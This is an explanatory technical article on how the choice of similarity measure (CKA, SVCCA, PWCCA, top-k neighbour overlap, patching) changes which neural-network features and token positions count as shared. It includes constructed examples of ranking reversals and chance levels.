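# How the choice of similarity measure changes which neural-network features and positions count as shared

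## What it means to call features or positions shared

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a trained neural network's outputs from the numbers inside it. Papers in the field often report that some internal part is shared, such as when two models have the same feature, French and English look alike at a certain layer, or two tasks use the same components. Each such report relies on a similarity measure, a rule that scores how alike two sets of internal numbers are. Many of these measures exist, and they do not always agree. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) applied four of them to 21 language models and got four different accounts of how much the models share between languages. What "shared" means in a report therefore depends partly on the measure. Researchers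 can determine how much through mathematics in some cases and through experiment in others.

### Activations, features and positions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Every head and MLP block takes in a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. The numbers at any point in the network are called activations.

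A position is a place in the token sequence where a researcher reads or replaces activations, such as the last token of a question or the token that names the subject. In most language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a late position can carry information about the whole prompt, but the first position can carry information only about the first token.

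To compare activations over many inputs, researchers stack them into a matrix. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard form, in which the activations of a layer's D neurons on N inputs make a matrix with N rows and D columns. Row i holds the layer's response to input i, and column j holds the activation of neuron j on every input. This matrix is called the representation. It depends on the inputs as well as the network, so another set of prompts gives a different representation of the same layer, and possibly a different similarity score.

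A feature is a direction or unit in a representation that responds to some property of the input, such as past tense. Single neurons are poor candidates for features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, according to evidence reviewed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving rarely active features almost orthogonal directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) examines this effect in very small networks.

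The common tool for pulling such features apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites an activation vector **x** as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + f_F**d**_F

Here **b** is a constant vector, each **d** is a learned direction, and each f is a non-negative number that measures how strongly that entry is active. An encoder computes the f values from **x**, and a decoder computes the sum. Training penalises both reconstruction error and total activity, so most f values are zero on any given token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million entries. In all three, fewer than 300 entries on average were active on a token, and the sums accounted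 for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some of the entries responded to the same concept in several languages, which is one of the simplest senses in which a feature can be called shared.

A latent is one entry of the dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues note that many researchers prefer this word to "feature", which has come to stand for several different ideas. A latent is a product of one training run and may not correspond to a feature of the underlying model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that nobody can verify whether it does without a ground truth. Sharkey and colleagues add that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature. In practice, "these two models share a feature" usually means that some matching rule has paired latents from two dictionaries.

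A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a task. The components are most often attention heads and MLP blocks, though *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) also builds circuits from individual neurons, with very different results.

### What is shared, and between what

A claim that something is shared can be about a whole layer, a single feature, a token position or a component. It can compare two models, two training seeds (runs that differ only in their random starting values), two languages or two tasks. These cases differ in what already corresponds before anyone computes a similarity score.

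When two models process the same texts, row i is the same sentence in both matrices, but the columns do not match, because neuron 17 in one model has no particular connection to neuron 17 in the other. For two languages within one model, the columns match because the neurons are the same, but translations are needed to pair the rows. Holmström and colleagues paired them using 1,012 sentences in ten languages. CKA and Interlingual Local Overlap, two of their four measures, use different evidence about the same model. CKA requires the paired sentences, while Interlingual Local Overlap requires no pairs and is based on how often a token's nearest neighbours come from a different language, using 10,000 tokens sampled from each language.

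Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same activations from different seeds do not order their latents the same way. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, therefore had to pair the latents before counting any as shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on one block of Llama 3 8B, they counted 30% as shared.

Comparing two tasks within one model poses the opposite difficulty, because the attention heads are the same in both tasks but the prompts have no natural pairing. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares a task in which the model must name the right person at the end of a sentence with one in which it must give the colour of an object, and finds that the circuits have about 78% of their attention heads in common. Such overlap can be interpreted in more than one way. *Causal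 Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial reuse of heads between a symbolic task and its natural-language counterpart, but notes that both tasks end in a yes-or-no answer. The model may use the common heads to weigh evidence, or only to produce the answer.

### Four measures and what each one ignores

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs, with most of the weight on the directions in which activations vary most. SVCCA keeps only the highest-variance directions of each representation and averages the best linear correlations between them. Top-k overlap is the share of top-k items that two ranked lists have in common. Patching replaces an activation from one run of a model with one from another run and measures how much the output changes.

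Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, observe that such measures are not interchangeable, because each rests on its own assumption about which changes to a representation are irrelevant. A change that a measure ignores is called an invariance. Rotation is the standard example. Suppose a layer has two neurons and responds to two inputs with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the space by 90 degrees changes these vectors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). For each input, the old and new vectors have a cosine similarity of zero, so a direct comparison shows no similarity. Yet the vectors for the two inputs are exactly as far apart as before, and a later layer could undo the rotation without loss. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, use a similar case to argue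 that the direct comparison is misleading and that the two representations are really identical.

A measure m is invariant to a family of transformations if m(R, R′) = m(φ(R), φ′(R′)) for all representations R and R′ and all φ and φ′ in the family. CKA is invariant to rotation and uniform scaling. SVCCA is also invariant to unequal stretching, as long as the stretching does not change which directions SVCCA keeps. Top-k overlap does not depend on the order of items within the top k or on anything ranked below them, and patching does not detect differences that have no effect on the measured output.

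Rotating a representation can make its axes lose their meaning. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". Similarly, a researcher who asks whether two models have the same *neurons* should not use a measure that is unaffected by rotation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), who brought CKA into this field in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, defend invariance to rotation on the ground that it fits how networks train by gradient descent. That is a reason to use such measures to compare layers, but it does not apply to questions about individual neurons.

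### The unit problem

CKA and SVCCA each take two whole matrices and return one number. Without modification, neither can rank positions or features by how shared they are, because a ranking needs one score per item.

Comparing positions requires a separate matrix for each position. Suppose a researcher has 300 English prompts built on one template and a French translation of each. She picks three positions by their role: the subject, the verb and the last token. For each position, she builds an English matrix and a French matrix of 300 rows each, with translations in matching rows, and computes one CKA score for the pair. She can then rank the three positions by score. She could not do this if she stacked all tokens into one tall matrix, which would give a single score for the layer, or if she averaged over the tokens in each sentence, which would remove the distinction between positions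 before the comparison.

CKA can be undefined even when it is constructed properly. Many models put the same special token at the start of every prompt, and since nothing comes before it, its activations never vary. All 300 rows are then equal, centring turns them into zeros, and CKA becomes zero divided by zero. Patching still gives a result at that position. It replaces each activation with an identical one, so the output does not change and the position counts as fully exchangeable.

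Similarity can also be scored for each input. Kolling and colleagues did this by comparing an input's similarities to all other inputs in one representation with those in the other. They tested the method on two image classifiers that differed only in their random initialisation, using 10,000 test images. Overall similarity was high, but on average 710 images scored below 0.85, which the single score for the layer did not show. The inputs with low scores were the ones on which the two networks tended to disagree.

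Features are harder to compare than positions. If CKA and SVCCA are given only the activations of one latent and its supposed partner, CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the two and SVCCA to the absolute correlation, so both measures rank every pair of latents identically. The alternative is to score groups of latents. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, first paired latents from two models by how strongly their activations correlate. They then built matrices in which each row is a latent's direction rather than an input, and ran SVCCA on groups such as latents for emotions. The resulting score applies to the whole group and depends on which pairs are included. It rose significantly once they removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens.

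Top-k overlap and patching can work on single items. A researcher can patch one head, latent or position and record the effect. With top-k overlap, a researcher can check whether an item appears in both lists. Where the lists hold an item's nearest neighbours, as in the version that Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, each item gets its own overlap fraction.

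The size of the components being compared can determine how much of a model counts as shared between tasks. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, once from attention heads and MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 per model) and once from individual MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model). They compared circuits by intersection over union (IoU), the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. With heads and blocks, one of their two extraction methods gave circuits for different tasks an IoU of 0.56. Switching off a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. With neurons, only the circuits of closely related tasks overlapped, and switching off a task's own circuit hurt it far more than switching off another's.

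In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found something similar for latents. Some latents almost never reappear when an SAE is retrained from a new seed, but the region of activation space they span together does. These latents therefore count as shared only when they are compared as a group.

### Scores, rankings and verdicts

A similarity measure gives each item a score, and sorting the scores gives a ranking. Calling an item shared also requires a threshold, which turns its score into a yes-or-no verdict. Papers often switch between scores, rankings and verdicts without saying so, although the three carry different information. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose one researcher reports three scores, a second reports their squares, and both use a threshold of 0.5.

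| Position | Score | Verdict | Squared score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 0.90 | shared | 0.81 | shared |
| Verb | 0.70 | shared | 0.49 | not shared |
| Last token | 0.40 | not shared | 0.16 | not shared |

Squaring is a monotone rescaling of these scores, so it never changes which of two is larger. It does change whether the verb counts as shared, even though the network is the same in both columns. The second researcher can remove this disagreement by lowering the threshold to 0.25. A ranking reversal, in which one measure scores A above B and another scores B above A, is more serious because no choice of thresholds or monotone rescaling can remove it.

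Squaring two similarity scores doesn't change which is higher, but squaring the correlations before averaging them into a score can. Kornblith and colleagues list two versions of SVCCA, one that averages the correlations and one that averages their squares. Suppose one pair of representations has correlations of 1.0 and 0.0, and another has 0.6 and 0.6. The plain averages are 0.5 and 0.6, so the second pair ranks as more similar. The averages of the squares are 0.5 and 0.36, so the first pair does.

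Papers use several kinds of threshold to decide what counts as shared. Paulo and Belrose call a latent shared only if its match has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and by that rule two SAEs for the small model Pythia 160M share 42% of their latents. Gerasimov and colleagues use the same 0.7 threshold to decide whether a latent has reappeared in another run. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Li and Subramani include a component in a task's circuit if it appears in a large enough share of the circuits for individual examples. When they raised that share from 85% to 100%, the task circuit went from covering 60.8% of an average example's circuit to covering 38.5%, with the extraction method that gave the IoU of 0.56.

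Some thresholds are easier to justify than others. The similarities that Paulo and Belrose measured fall into two clusters, one high and one low, and relatively few of the latents that Gerasimov and colleagues studied lie between those that nearly always return and those that almost never do. When few items lie in the middle, a small change to a threshold there reclassifies few of them. Sharing between languages does not appear to have such a gap. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that grammatical mechanisms transfer between languages to varying degrees, and transfer more when the languages are closer in structure. A ranking or the scores themselves would report this finding better than a yes-or-no verdict, which would have to divide a continuum.

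## Shared geometry: CKA and SVCCA

In the running example of translated prompts, let X be the matrix of English activations at one token position and Y its French counterpart. CKA and SVCCA both depend on how much X and Y vary together across the prompts. But they weight the directions of variation differently, and that difference alone can make them rank two positions in opposite orders.

### Linear CKA

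The calculation starts with centring, which means subtracting each column's mean so that every neuron averages zero over the prompts. The next step is to form XXᵀ, a table with one row and one column per prompt. Its entry for prompts i and j is the dot product of their activation vectors, which is large when the layer responds to the two prompts in a similar way. YYᵀ is the same table for French. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the products gives a large number if prompts that resemble each other in English also do so in French. Dividing by the sizes of the two tables puts the result between 0 and 1:

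CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator uses an identity given by Kornblith and colleagues, that the sum over pairs of prompts equals the sum of squared dot products between every column of X and every column of Y, so the columns need no pairing. This is linear CKA. Other versions replace the dot product between prompts with a different similarity, such as one that falls off with distance.

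CKA's invariances follow from the tables of dot products it compares. Rotating X by a matrix U gives XU, and XU(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so the table stays the same. Multiplying all activations by a constant multiplies the table by a constant, and the division in CKA cancels it. Stretching one direction more than the others changes the dot products and therefore changes CKA.

To see how much each direction counts, it helps to rewrite the formula in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions of a representation in order of how much the activations vary along them. Let λᵢ be the variance of X along its i-th component, μⱼ the variance of Y along its j-th, and rᵢⱼ the correlation over the prompts between the two. Then

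CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²)

Each squared correlation has a weight equal to the product of two variances. If one shared component has 100 times the variance of another in both languages, it counts 10,000 times as much.

### Canonical correlation and SVCCA

SVCCA builds on canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA first finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly over the prompts. Their correlation, ρ₁, is the first canonical correlation. The second, ρ₂, comes from the most strongly correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair. CCA repeats this until the smaller representation has no dimensions left. The mean canonical correlation is the average of the ρ values.

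Correlation does not depend on units, so stretching a direction has no effect on it. More generally, canonical correlations stay the same under any invertible linear map of X, because the same set of weighted sums remains available. The contrast with CKA is clearest in the version that averages the squared canonical correlations. This average equals Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ² / p, where p is the number of dimensions in the smaller representation. It uses the same squared correlations rᵢⱼ² as CKA but leaves out the variances, so every direction counts equally, however little the activations vary along it.

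Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, saw a problem with this. They imagined a representation A with 50 dimensions and two others, B and C, with 200 dimensions each. Both B and C contain the 50 dimensions of A. The other 150 are noise in B but useful in C. CCA gives the same correlations for A and B as for A and C, although A captures everything of value in B and only part of what is in C. Their remedy was to put a filter before CCA:

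1. Find the principal components of each representation, using a singular value decomposition.
2. Keep the largest components until they account for a set share of the variance, usually 99%, and discard the rest.
3. Apply CCA to what remains and average the correlations.

Variance therefore matters in SVCCA, but only at the cut-off. A component either counts in full or does not count at all.

### A constructed example with opposite rankings

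In this invented example, the activations at each of two positions, P and Q, vary along ten independent directions in each language. One direction has variance 100, and the other nine have variances of about 1, slightly unequal so that they have a fixed order, which is the same in both languages. At P, only the large direction is shared, meaning that it takes the same values for an English prompt and its French translation. The nine small directions in English are unrelated to those in French. At Q, the nine small directions are shared and the large one is not. There are enough prompts that unrelated directions have a correlation of zero. With fewer, chance correlations would raise the scores.

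| Measure | P | Q | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.999 | 0.001 | P |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.10 | 0.90 | Q |
| SVCCA, keeping 90% of variance | 1.00 | 0.00 | P |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | 0.11 | 0.89 | Q |

The CKA denominator is 100² + 9 × 1² = 10,009 at both positions, and the numerator is 100² = 10,000 at P and 9 at Q. For the mean canonical correlation, one of ten directions matches at P and nine of ten at Q.

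The choice of cut-off can reverse an SVCCA ranking, so a reported ranking is incomplete without it. The total variance here is 109, and the large direction accounts for 91.7% of it. A 90% cut-off keeps only that direction, which matches perfectly at P and not at all at Q. A 99% cut-off also keeps eight small directions, so one of the nine matches at P and eight match at Q. A 91% cut-off puts P first, a 92% cut-off keeps two directions and produces a tie, and a 93% cut-off puts Q first.

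Even a stated cut-off is ambiguous unless it is clear what quantity it applies to. Raghu and colleagues describe the 99% as a share of variance in their main text, but the formula in their appendix sums singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. In this example, the singular values are proportional to one 10 and nine 1s, which add up to 19, so the large direction accounts for only 53% of the total. If the cut-off applies to the sum of singular values, 90% keeps nine directions and 99% keeps all ten, and both rank Q above P.

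All of these scores are correct. At P, the distances between French prompts closely follow the distances between English prompts because one direction dominates both, but the other nine directions have nothing in common across the two languages. At Q, most directions match, but the overall arrangement of the prompts does not. Whether P or Q is "more shared" depends on whether a researcher cares more about the arrangement of the prompts or the number of matching directions.

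CKA and the mean canonical correlation disagree only because the variances are unequal. If the nine small directions were ten times as long at both positions and in both languages, all ten directions would have a variance of about 100. CKA would then fall to 0.1 at P and rise to 0.9 at Q, matching the mean canonical correlation, which would be unchanged.

### The dispute over invariance

Researchers have argued since 2017 about which invariances a similarity measure should have. Raghu and colleagues favoured invariance to all invertible linear maps because it allows comparisons between networks whose neurons do not correspond. This invariance also fits how a network uses its activations. If the next layer is fully connected, changing its weights can undo any invertible linear map of the activations and keep the network's output the same.

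The first revision kept CCA but changed how the correlations were averaged. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) objected that a plain mean treats all canonical directions as equally important to the layer. They compared layers during training with their final states and found that many correlations were still changing well after the networks' performance had settled. The 100 directions that had converged most by the middle of training remained stable for the rest of it, while the 100 that had converged least kept drifting, which suggested that these were noise.

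Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) weights each canonical correlation by how much of the layer's activity its direction accounts for. If hᵢ lists the values of the i-th canonical direction over the inputs and zⱼ those of neuron j, the weight is proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|. In a synthetic test with some shared and some unshared dimensions, the unweighted mean of the correlations fell sharply as the unshared proportion rose, PWCCA barely changed, and SVCCA was in between.

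PWCCA and unweighted CCA can also lead to different findings. Morcos and colleagues trained five image classifiers on correct labels and five on random labels, which the networks could only memorise. By PWCCA, the networks trained on correct labels were more similar to each other in their later layers than the memorising networks. Unweighted CCA gave the same broad pattern but, unlike PWCCA, did not show the correctly trained networks becoming more similar in the last two layers.

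PWCCA's weights are less extreme than CKA's. In the example above, if each direction has its own neuron and the canonical directions line up with the neurons, the weights are proportional to the directions' standard deviations, 10 and 1. P then scores 10/19, or 0.53, and Q scores 9/19, or 0.47, whereas their CKA scores differ by a factor of about a thousand. The condition about neurons matters because PWCCA, unlike CKA and CCA, is not invariant to rotation.

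Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity measure should not be invariant to all invertible linear maps, partly because they proved that any measure with this invariance gives the same result whatever the activations are, once a representation has at least as many independent dimensions as there are inputs. For example, after centring, the activations for the 300 translated prompts can span at most 299 dimensions. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the columns of X will usually span all 299, as will the columns of Y, so a weighted sum of either set can reproduce any centred pattern over the prompts. Every canonical correlation is then 1 at the subject, the verb and the last token, and would still be 1 if the translations were shuffled. SVCCA avoids this only if its cut-off leaves far fewer dimensions than prompts. CKA does not have this limit, though it has its own chance level.

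The theorem is a reason to use more inputs, but Kornblith and colleagues also argued that stretching the activations matters in itself. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so a network would train differently on stretched activations even though a later layer could undo the stretch. They also found that networks trained from different seeds develop similar large principal components. If scale is consistent between networks and affects learning, a measure that ignores scale discards real information.

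One test of the measures used ten convolutional image networks that differed only in their seeds. For each layer of one network, the test checked whether the most similar layer of another network was the one at the same depth. A second version used 75,804 tokens, far more than the number of dimensions, to compare ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. The table gives the percentage of layers matched correctly. The transformer figures are for activations read from the residual stream.

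| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformer encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 |
| SVCCA, 99% cut-off | 9.9 | 75.9 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4 | 90.9 |

The convolutional results strongly supported CKA, and no other SVCCA cut-off that Kornblith and colleagues tried revealed the layer structure. On transformers, however, linear CKA scored below all three measures based on CCA, although a non-linear version of CKA matched 98.1% of layers. Since most current language models are transformers, linear CKA's 99.3% on convolutional networks is a poor guide to how it will perform on language models. The test also relies on the assumption that layers at the same depth should be the most similar, which is itself a judgement about what should count as the same.

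Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, started from a similar assumption, then tried to replace it with an external criterion. They studied BERT, a transformer language model, and added a third kind of measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is the gap that remains after rotating one representation as close as possible to the other.

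The first test compared layers within one model and between two models trained from different seeds, averaging over five pairs of models. By PWCCA, layer 7 of the first model was further from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer of the first, so the random seed affected the distance more than depth did. CKA did better, rating layer 7 of the first model as closer to layer 7 of the second than to layers 4 and 10 of the first.

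CKA performed worst in the second test. Ding and colleagues deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and used a simple classifier to check how well the remaining activations revealed whether a sentence was positive or negative. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two seeds. PWCCA detected the change after about 55% of the components had been deleted, when the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 75%. The Procrustes distance detected it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%. CKA detected it only at 97%, with accuracy at 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Ding and colleagues say that CKA misses changes in all but the top 10 components, though the 97% figure implies about 23 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's layers. The directions that CKA almost ignored held much of the information that the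 classifier needed.

These tests each have a built-in idea of what a good measure should ignore. Ding and colleagues therefore went on to check whether larger distances between representations went with larger differences in measured performance, using rank correlations. No measure won throughout:

- When the representations came from different layers and seeds, CKA had a correlation of 0.905 with differences in sentiment accuracy, the Procrustes distance 0.890 and PWCCA 0.829.
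- When they differed in seeds and in how many components remained, PWCCA had 0.870, Procrustes 0.860 and CKA 0.751.
- When they came from models with different seeds for both pretraining and fine-tuning, no measure had a correlation above 0.25 with accuracy on two sets of unusual test sentences.

Among 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned with different seeds, accuracy on one set of deliberately misleading sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. PWCCA tracked those differences best, with a correlation of 0.568, compared with 0.462 for CKA. Some of PWCCA's sensitivity to seeds therefore reflected real differences in what the models could do, which weakens the assumption behind the first test.

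CKA can also change when the network's behaviour does not. Davari and colleagues reported in 2023 that they could change CKA while leaving a network's function almost unchanged. The tenfold stretch in the constructed example shows one way to do this. If a fully connected layer comes next, dividing its weights for the nine small directions by ten cancels the stretch exactly, but CKA at Q still goes from 0.001 to 0.9. A change in CKA between two training checkpoints alone therefore does not show that the network has begun to compute something different.

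### Where high scores must agree

There is a limit to how much the measures can disagree. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that when linear CKA is close enough to 1, two other scores must also be high. The first is Procrustes similarity, which here allows a change of overall scale as well as a rotation. The second comes from ridge regression, which predicts one representation from the other with a linear map and penalizes large weights.

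Their proof begins with the tables of dot products. If CKA is close to 1, the two tables are nearly the same after rescaling, and two sets of points with nearly the same dot products must nearly coincide after a rotation. Let E be the squared error that remains after the best rotation and rescaling, as a fraction of the total variance of Y. The bound can then be written as

E ≤ √(2r(1 − CKA)) · √Σμⱼ² / Σμⱼ

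where r is the rank of the difference between the rescaled tables and is at most the combined number of dimensions of X and Y. Because a rotation with rescaling is one of the linear maps available to regression, the best linear prediction must explain at least 1 − E of the variance.

At position P, for example, r is 18, from nine unshared directions in each language, and CKA is 0.9991, so E can be at most 0.165. The actual error is 0.158, close to the bound. Linear regression must explain at least 83% of the variance, and it explains 100/109, or 92%.

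The guarantee becomes weaker as the number of dimensions grows. Another invented position has one shared direction of variance 1,000 and 1,000 unshared directions of variance 1. Its CKA is 1,000² / (1,000² + 1,000), or 0.999, about the same as at P. But the shared direction accounts for only half the variance, so regression explains only 50%. The bound allows E to be as large as 1, so it guarantees nothing. In a layer with a thousand or more dimensions, even a CKA of 0.999 may be too low to rule out a large disagreement with other measures.

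*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) searched numerically for possible combinations of scores. It found that a high angular Procrustes score (the Procrustes score expressed as an angle) implied a high CKA, but the reverse did not hold. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem guarantees the reverse only when CKA is very near 1, which helps to reconcile the theorem with this result.

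For ridge regression, the converse of the theorem fails because two layers can predict each other perfectly and still have a CKA near zero. Yamins and Nayebi construct two layers from the same two neurons. One layer has M copies of the first neuron and one of the second, and the other has one copy of the first and M of the second. They divide each neuron's outgoing weights among its copies, so both layers pass exactly the same signal to the next. Each layer also predicts the other perfectly by a linear map. But copying a neuron increases the variance along its direction, and CKA equals 2M/(M² + 1), which is 1 for M = 1, 0.20 for M = 10 and 0.02 for M = 100.

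Yamins and Nayebi conclude more broadly from their other theorems that the choice of measure matters little when two networks have no redundant units and both solve a sufficiently hard task. For CKA, this holds only after a correction that removes duplicated and rescaled features. The conclusion also does not cover a comparison such as P and Q, which concerns two languages within one network. The theorems about adjacent layers assume that an invertible linear map can turn one representation into the other, at least approximately. If English and French activations were related in that way at both positions, every canonical correlation would be 1 and P and Q would tie. The two positions get opposite rankings because each is only partly shared, and Yamins and Nayebi note that real representations almost never match exactly.

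## Shared neighbours and top-ranked items: top-k overlap and chance levels

CKA and SVCCA work with activation values, while top-k overlap uses the values only to rank items and then compares the top k items in the two lists. Papers apply the name to lists of different kinds of items, so two top-k overlaps for the same pair of models may measure largely unrelated things.

### Lists of neighbours, inputs and features

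Neighbour overlap compares which inputs lie close together. For each of n prompts, let N_X(i) be the k other prompts whose English activations are closest to those of prompt i, and let N_Y(i) be the same list for French. Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mutual k-NN) is the average share of neighbours in common:

mutual k-NN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Here | | is the number of items in a set. The two matrices must have corresponding rows, but not necessarily corresponding columns. Any change that keeps each prompt's neighbours the same, such as rotation or uniform scaling, leaves the score unchanged. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that a nonlinear change to all distances can lower CKA while preserving their order, and therefore every list of neighbours.

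The top-input overlap of two features f and g is |T(f) ∩ T(g)| / k, where T(f) is the set of k inputs on which f is most active. Researchers can apply it to SAE latents by listing each latent's top-activating tokens.

Active-feature overlap compares two inputs, or two sets of inputs, by the k features most active on each. If A(x) is the set of those features for input x, the score for an English prompt x and its translation y is |A(x) ∩ A(y)| / k. This measure requires features that already correspond, as they do when one model processes both languages.

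Swapping neurons 17 and 18 in every French activation doesn't change neighbour overlap, because the distances between French activations stay the same. But it can take neuron 17's top-input overlap from 1 to 0, because the French inputs that most activate neuron 17 are now the ones that used to most activate neuron 18. Active-feature overlap changes only for prompts where the English and French lists each contain exactly one of the two neurons.

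Some papers report IoU instead. If two lists of k items have m in common, their overlap is m/k and their IoU is m/(2k − m), so two lists of ten with five items in common have an overlap of 0.5 and an IoU of 0.33. For single pairs of equally long lists, a higher overlap always means a higher IoU, but averages over prompts can rank two positions in opposite orders. If half the prompts at one position keep all their neighbours and the other half keep none, both averages are 0.5. If every prompt at another position keeps six of ten neighbours, the average overlap is higher, at 0.6, but the average IoU is lower, at 6/14, or 0.43. IoU also falls when the lists differ in length, which matters for circuits. For example, a set of 10 components that lies entirely inside a set of 40 has an IoU of 0.25 with it.

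### How k can reverse a ranking

In the following invented example, one prompt has the same four nearest neighbours in English at the subject and at the verb, but its French neighbours differ between the two positions.

| List | Neighbours, nearest first | Overlap with English, k = 2 | Overlap with English, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, both positions | a, b, c, d | | |
| French, subject | a, b, e, f | 1.0 | 0.5 |
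| French, verb | c, d, a, b | 0.0 | 1.0 |

With k = 2, the subject looks fully shared and the verb does not look shared at all. With k = 4, the verb ranks first because its four neighbours match, though in a different order.

For neighbour overlap, the number of prompts matters as much as k. The ten nearest neighbours among 100 prompts are much further away than the ten nearest among 100,000. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the ratio of k to the number of inputs as the scale of the comparison, and show that enlarging the evaluation set while keeping k fixed tests agreement at shorter distances.

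The constructed positions P and Q from the comparison of CKA and SVCCA show that neighbour overlap can rank positions differently depending on how large k is relative to the number of prompts. Activations at both positions vary along one large direction and nine small ones. The languages share only the large direction at P and only the small ones at Q. When k is half the number of prompts, the large direction mostly determines which prompts count as near, so neighbour overlap ranks P first. If k stays at 10 while the number of prompts grows, the ten nearest prompts will eventually be close in all ten directions. A close neighbour in English is then also close in French along the shared directions, but it has to be close by chance along the others, of which there is one at Q and nine at P. Both scores fall towards zero, but P's falls much faster, so Q eventually ranks first.

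Active-feature overlap gives P and Q the same score. We treat the ten directions as features and call the k with the highest variance active. In both languages, the large direction has the highest variance and the nine small ones follow in the same order. The English and French lists are therefore identical at both positions, and the overlap is 100% for every k from 1 to 10. Yet nine of the features at P, and the largest one at Q, take values in English that are unrelated to their values in French. Shuffling the translations would not lower the score, because it does not change any feature's variance.

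### What unrelated data score

A similarity of 0.5 means little without the chance level, which is the score that unrelated data would get. For neighbour overlap, the chance level is exactly k/(n − 1), where n is the number of prompts and k is the number of neighbours listed for each. If two representations are independent, each of a prompt's neighbours in one has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being in its list in the other, because that list contains k of the n − 1 other prompts. With 1,000 prompts and k = 10, the expected score is about 0.01, whatever the width of the layer.

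CKA's chance level does depend on width. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove the first half of the following derivation. Suppose two independent representations, X and Y, each have d uncorrelated neurons with variance 1. The true covariance between a neuron in X and a neuron in Y is zero, but the squared sample covariance over n prompts averages 1/(n − 1). There are d² such pairs, so the squared covariances add up to d²/(n − 1) on average. This sum is CKA's numerator, up to a factor that cancels.

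The denominator is the same kind of sum for each representation with itself. The d neurons have variances of about 1, which contribute about d, and chance covariances between different neurons contribute roughly another d²/n. Dividing gives

CKA by chance ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = (d/n) / (1 + d/n) = d / (n + d)

The formula is approximate because it divides one average by another, but it can be checked for very narrow and very wide layers. With one neuron in each representation, CKA is a squared correlation, which averages exactly 1/(n − 1) for independent normal data, while the formula gives 1/(n + 1). For very wide layers, the formula approaches 1. Gröger and colleagues prove the same limit for partly related representations. In their example, the measured CKA tends to 1 as the layer gets wider with n fixed, whatever the true CKA is between 0 and 1.

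| Prompts | Width | Linear CKA by chance | Mutual k-NN by chance, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 300 | 4,096 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

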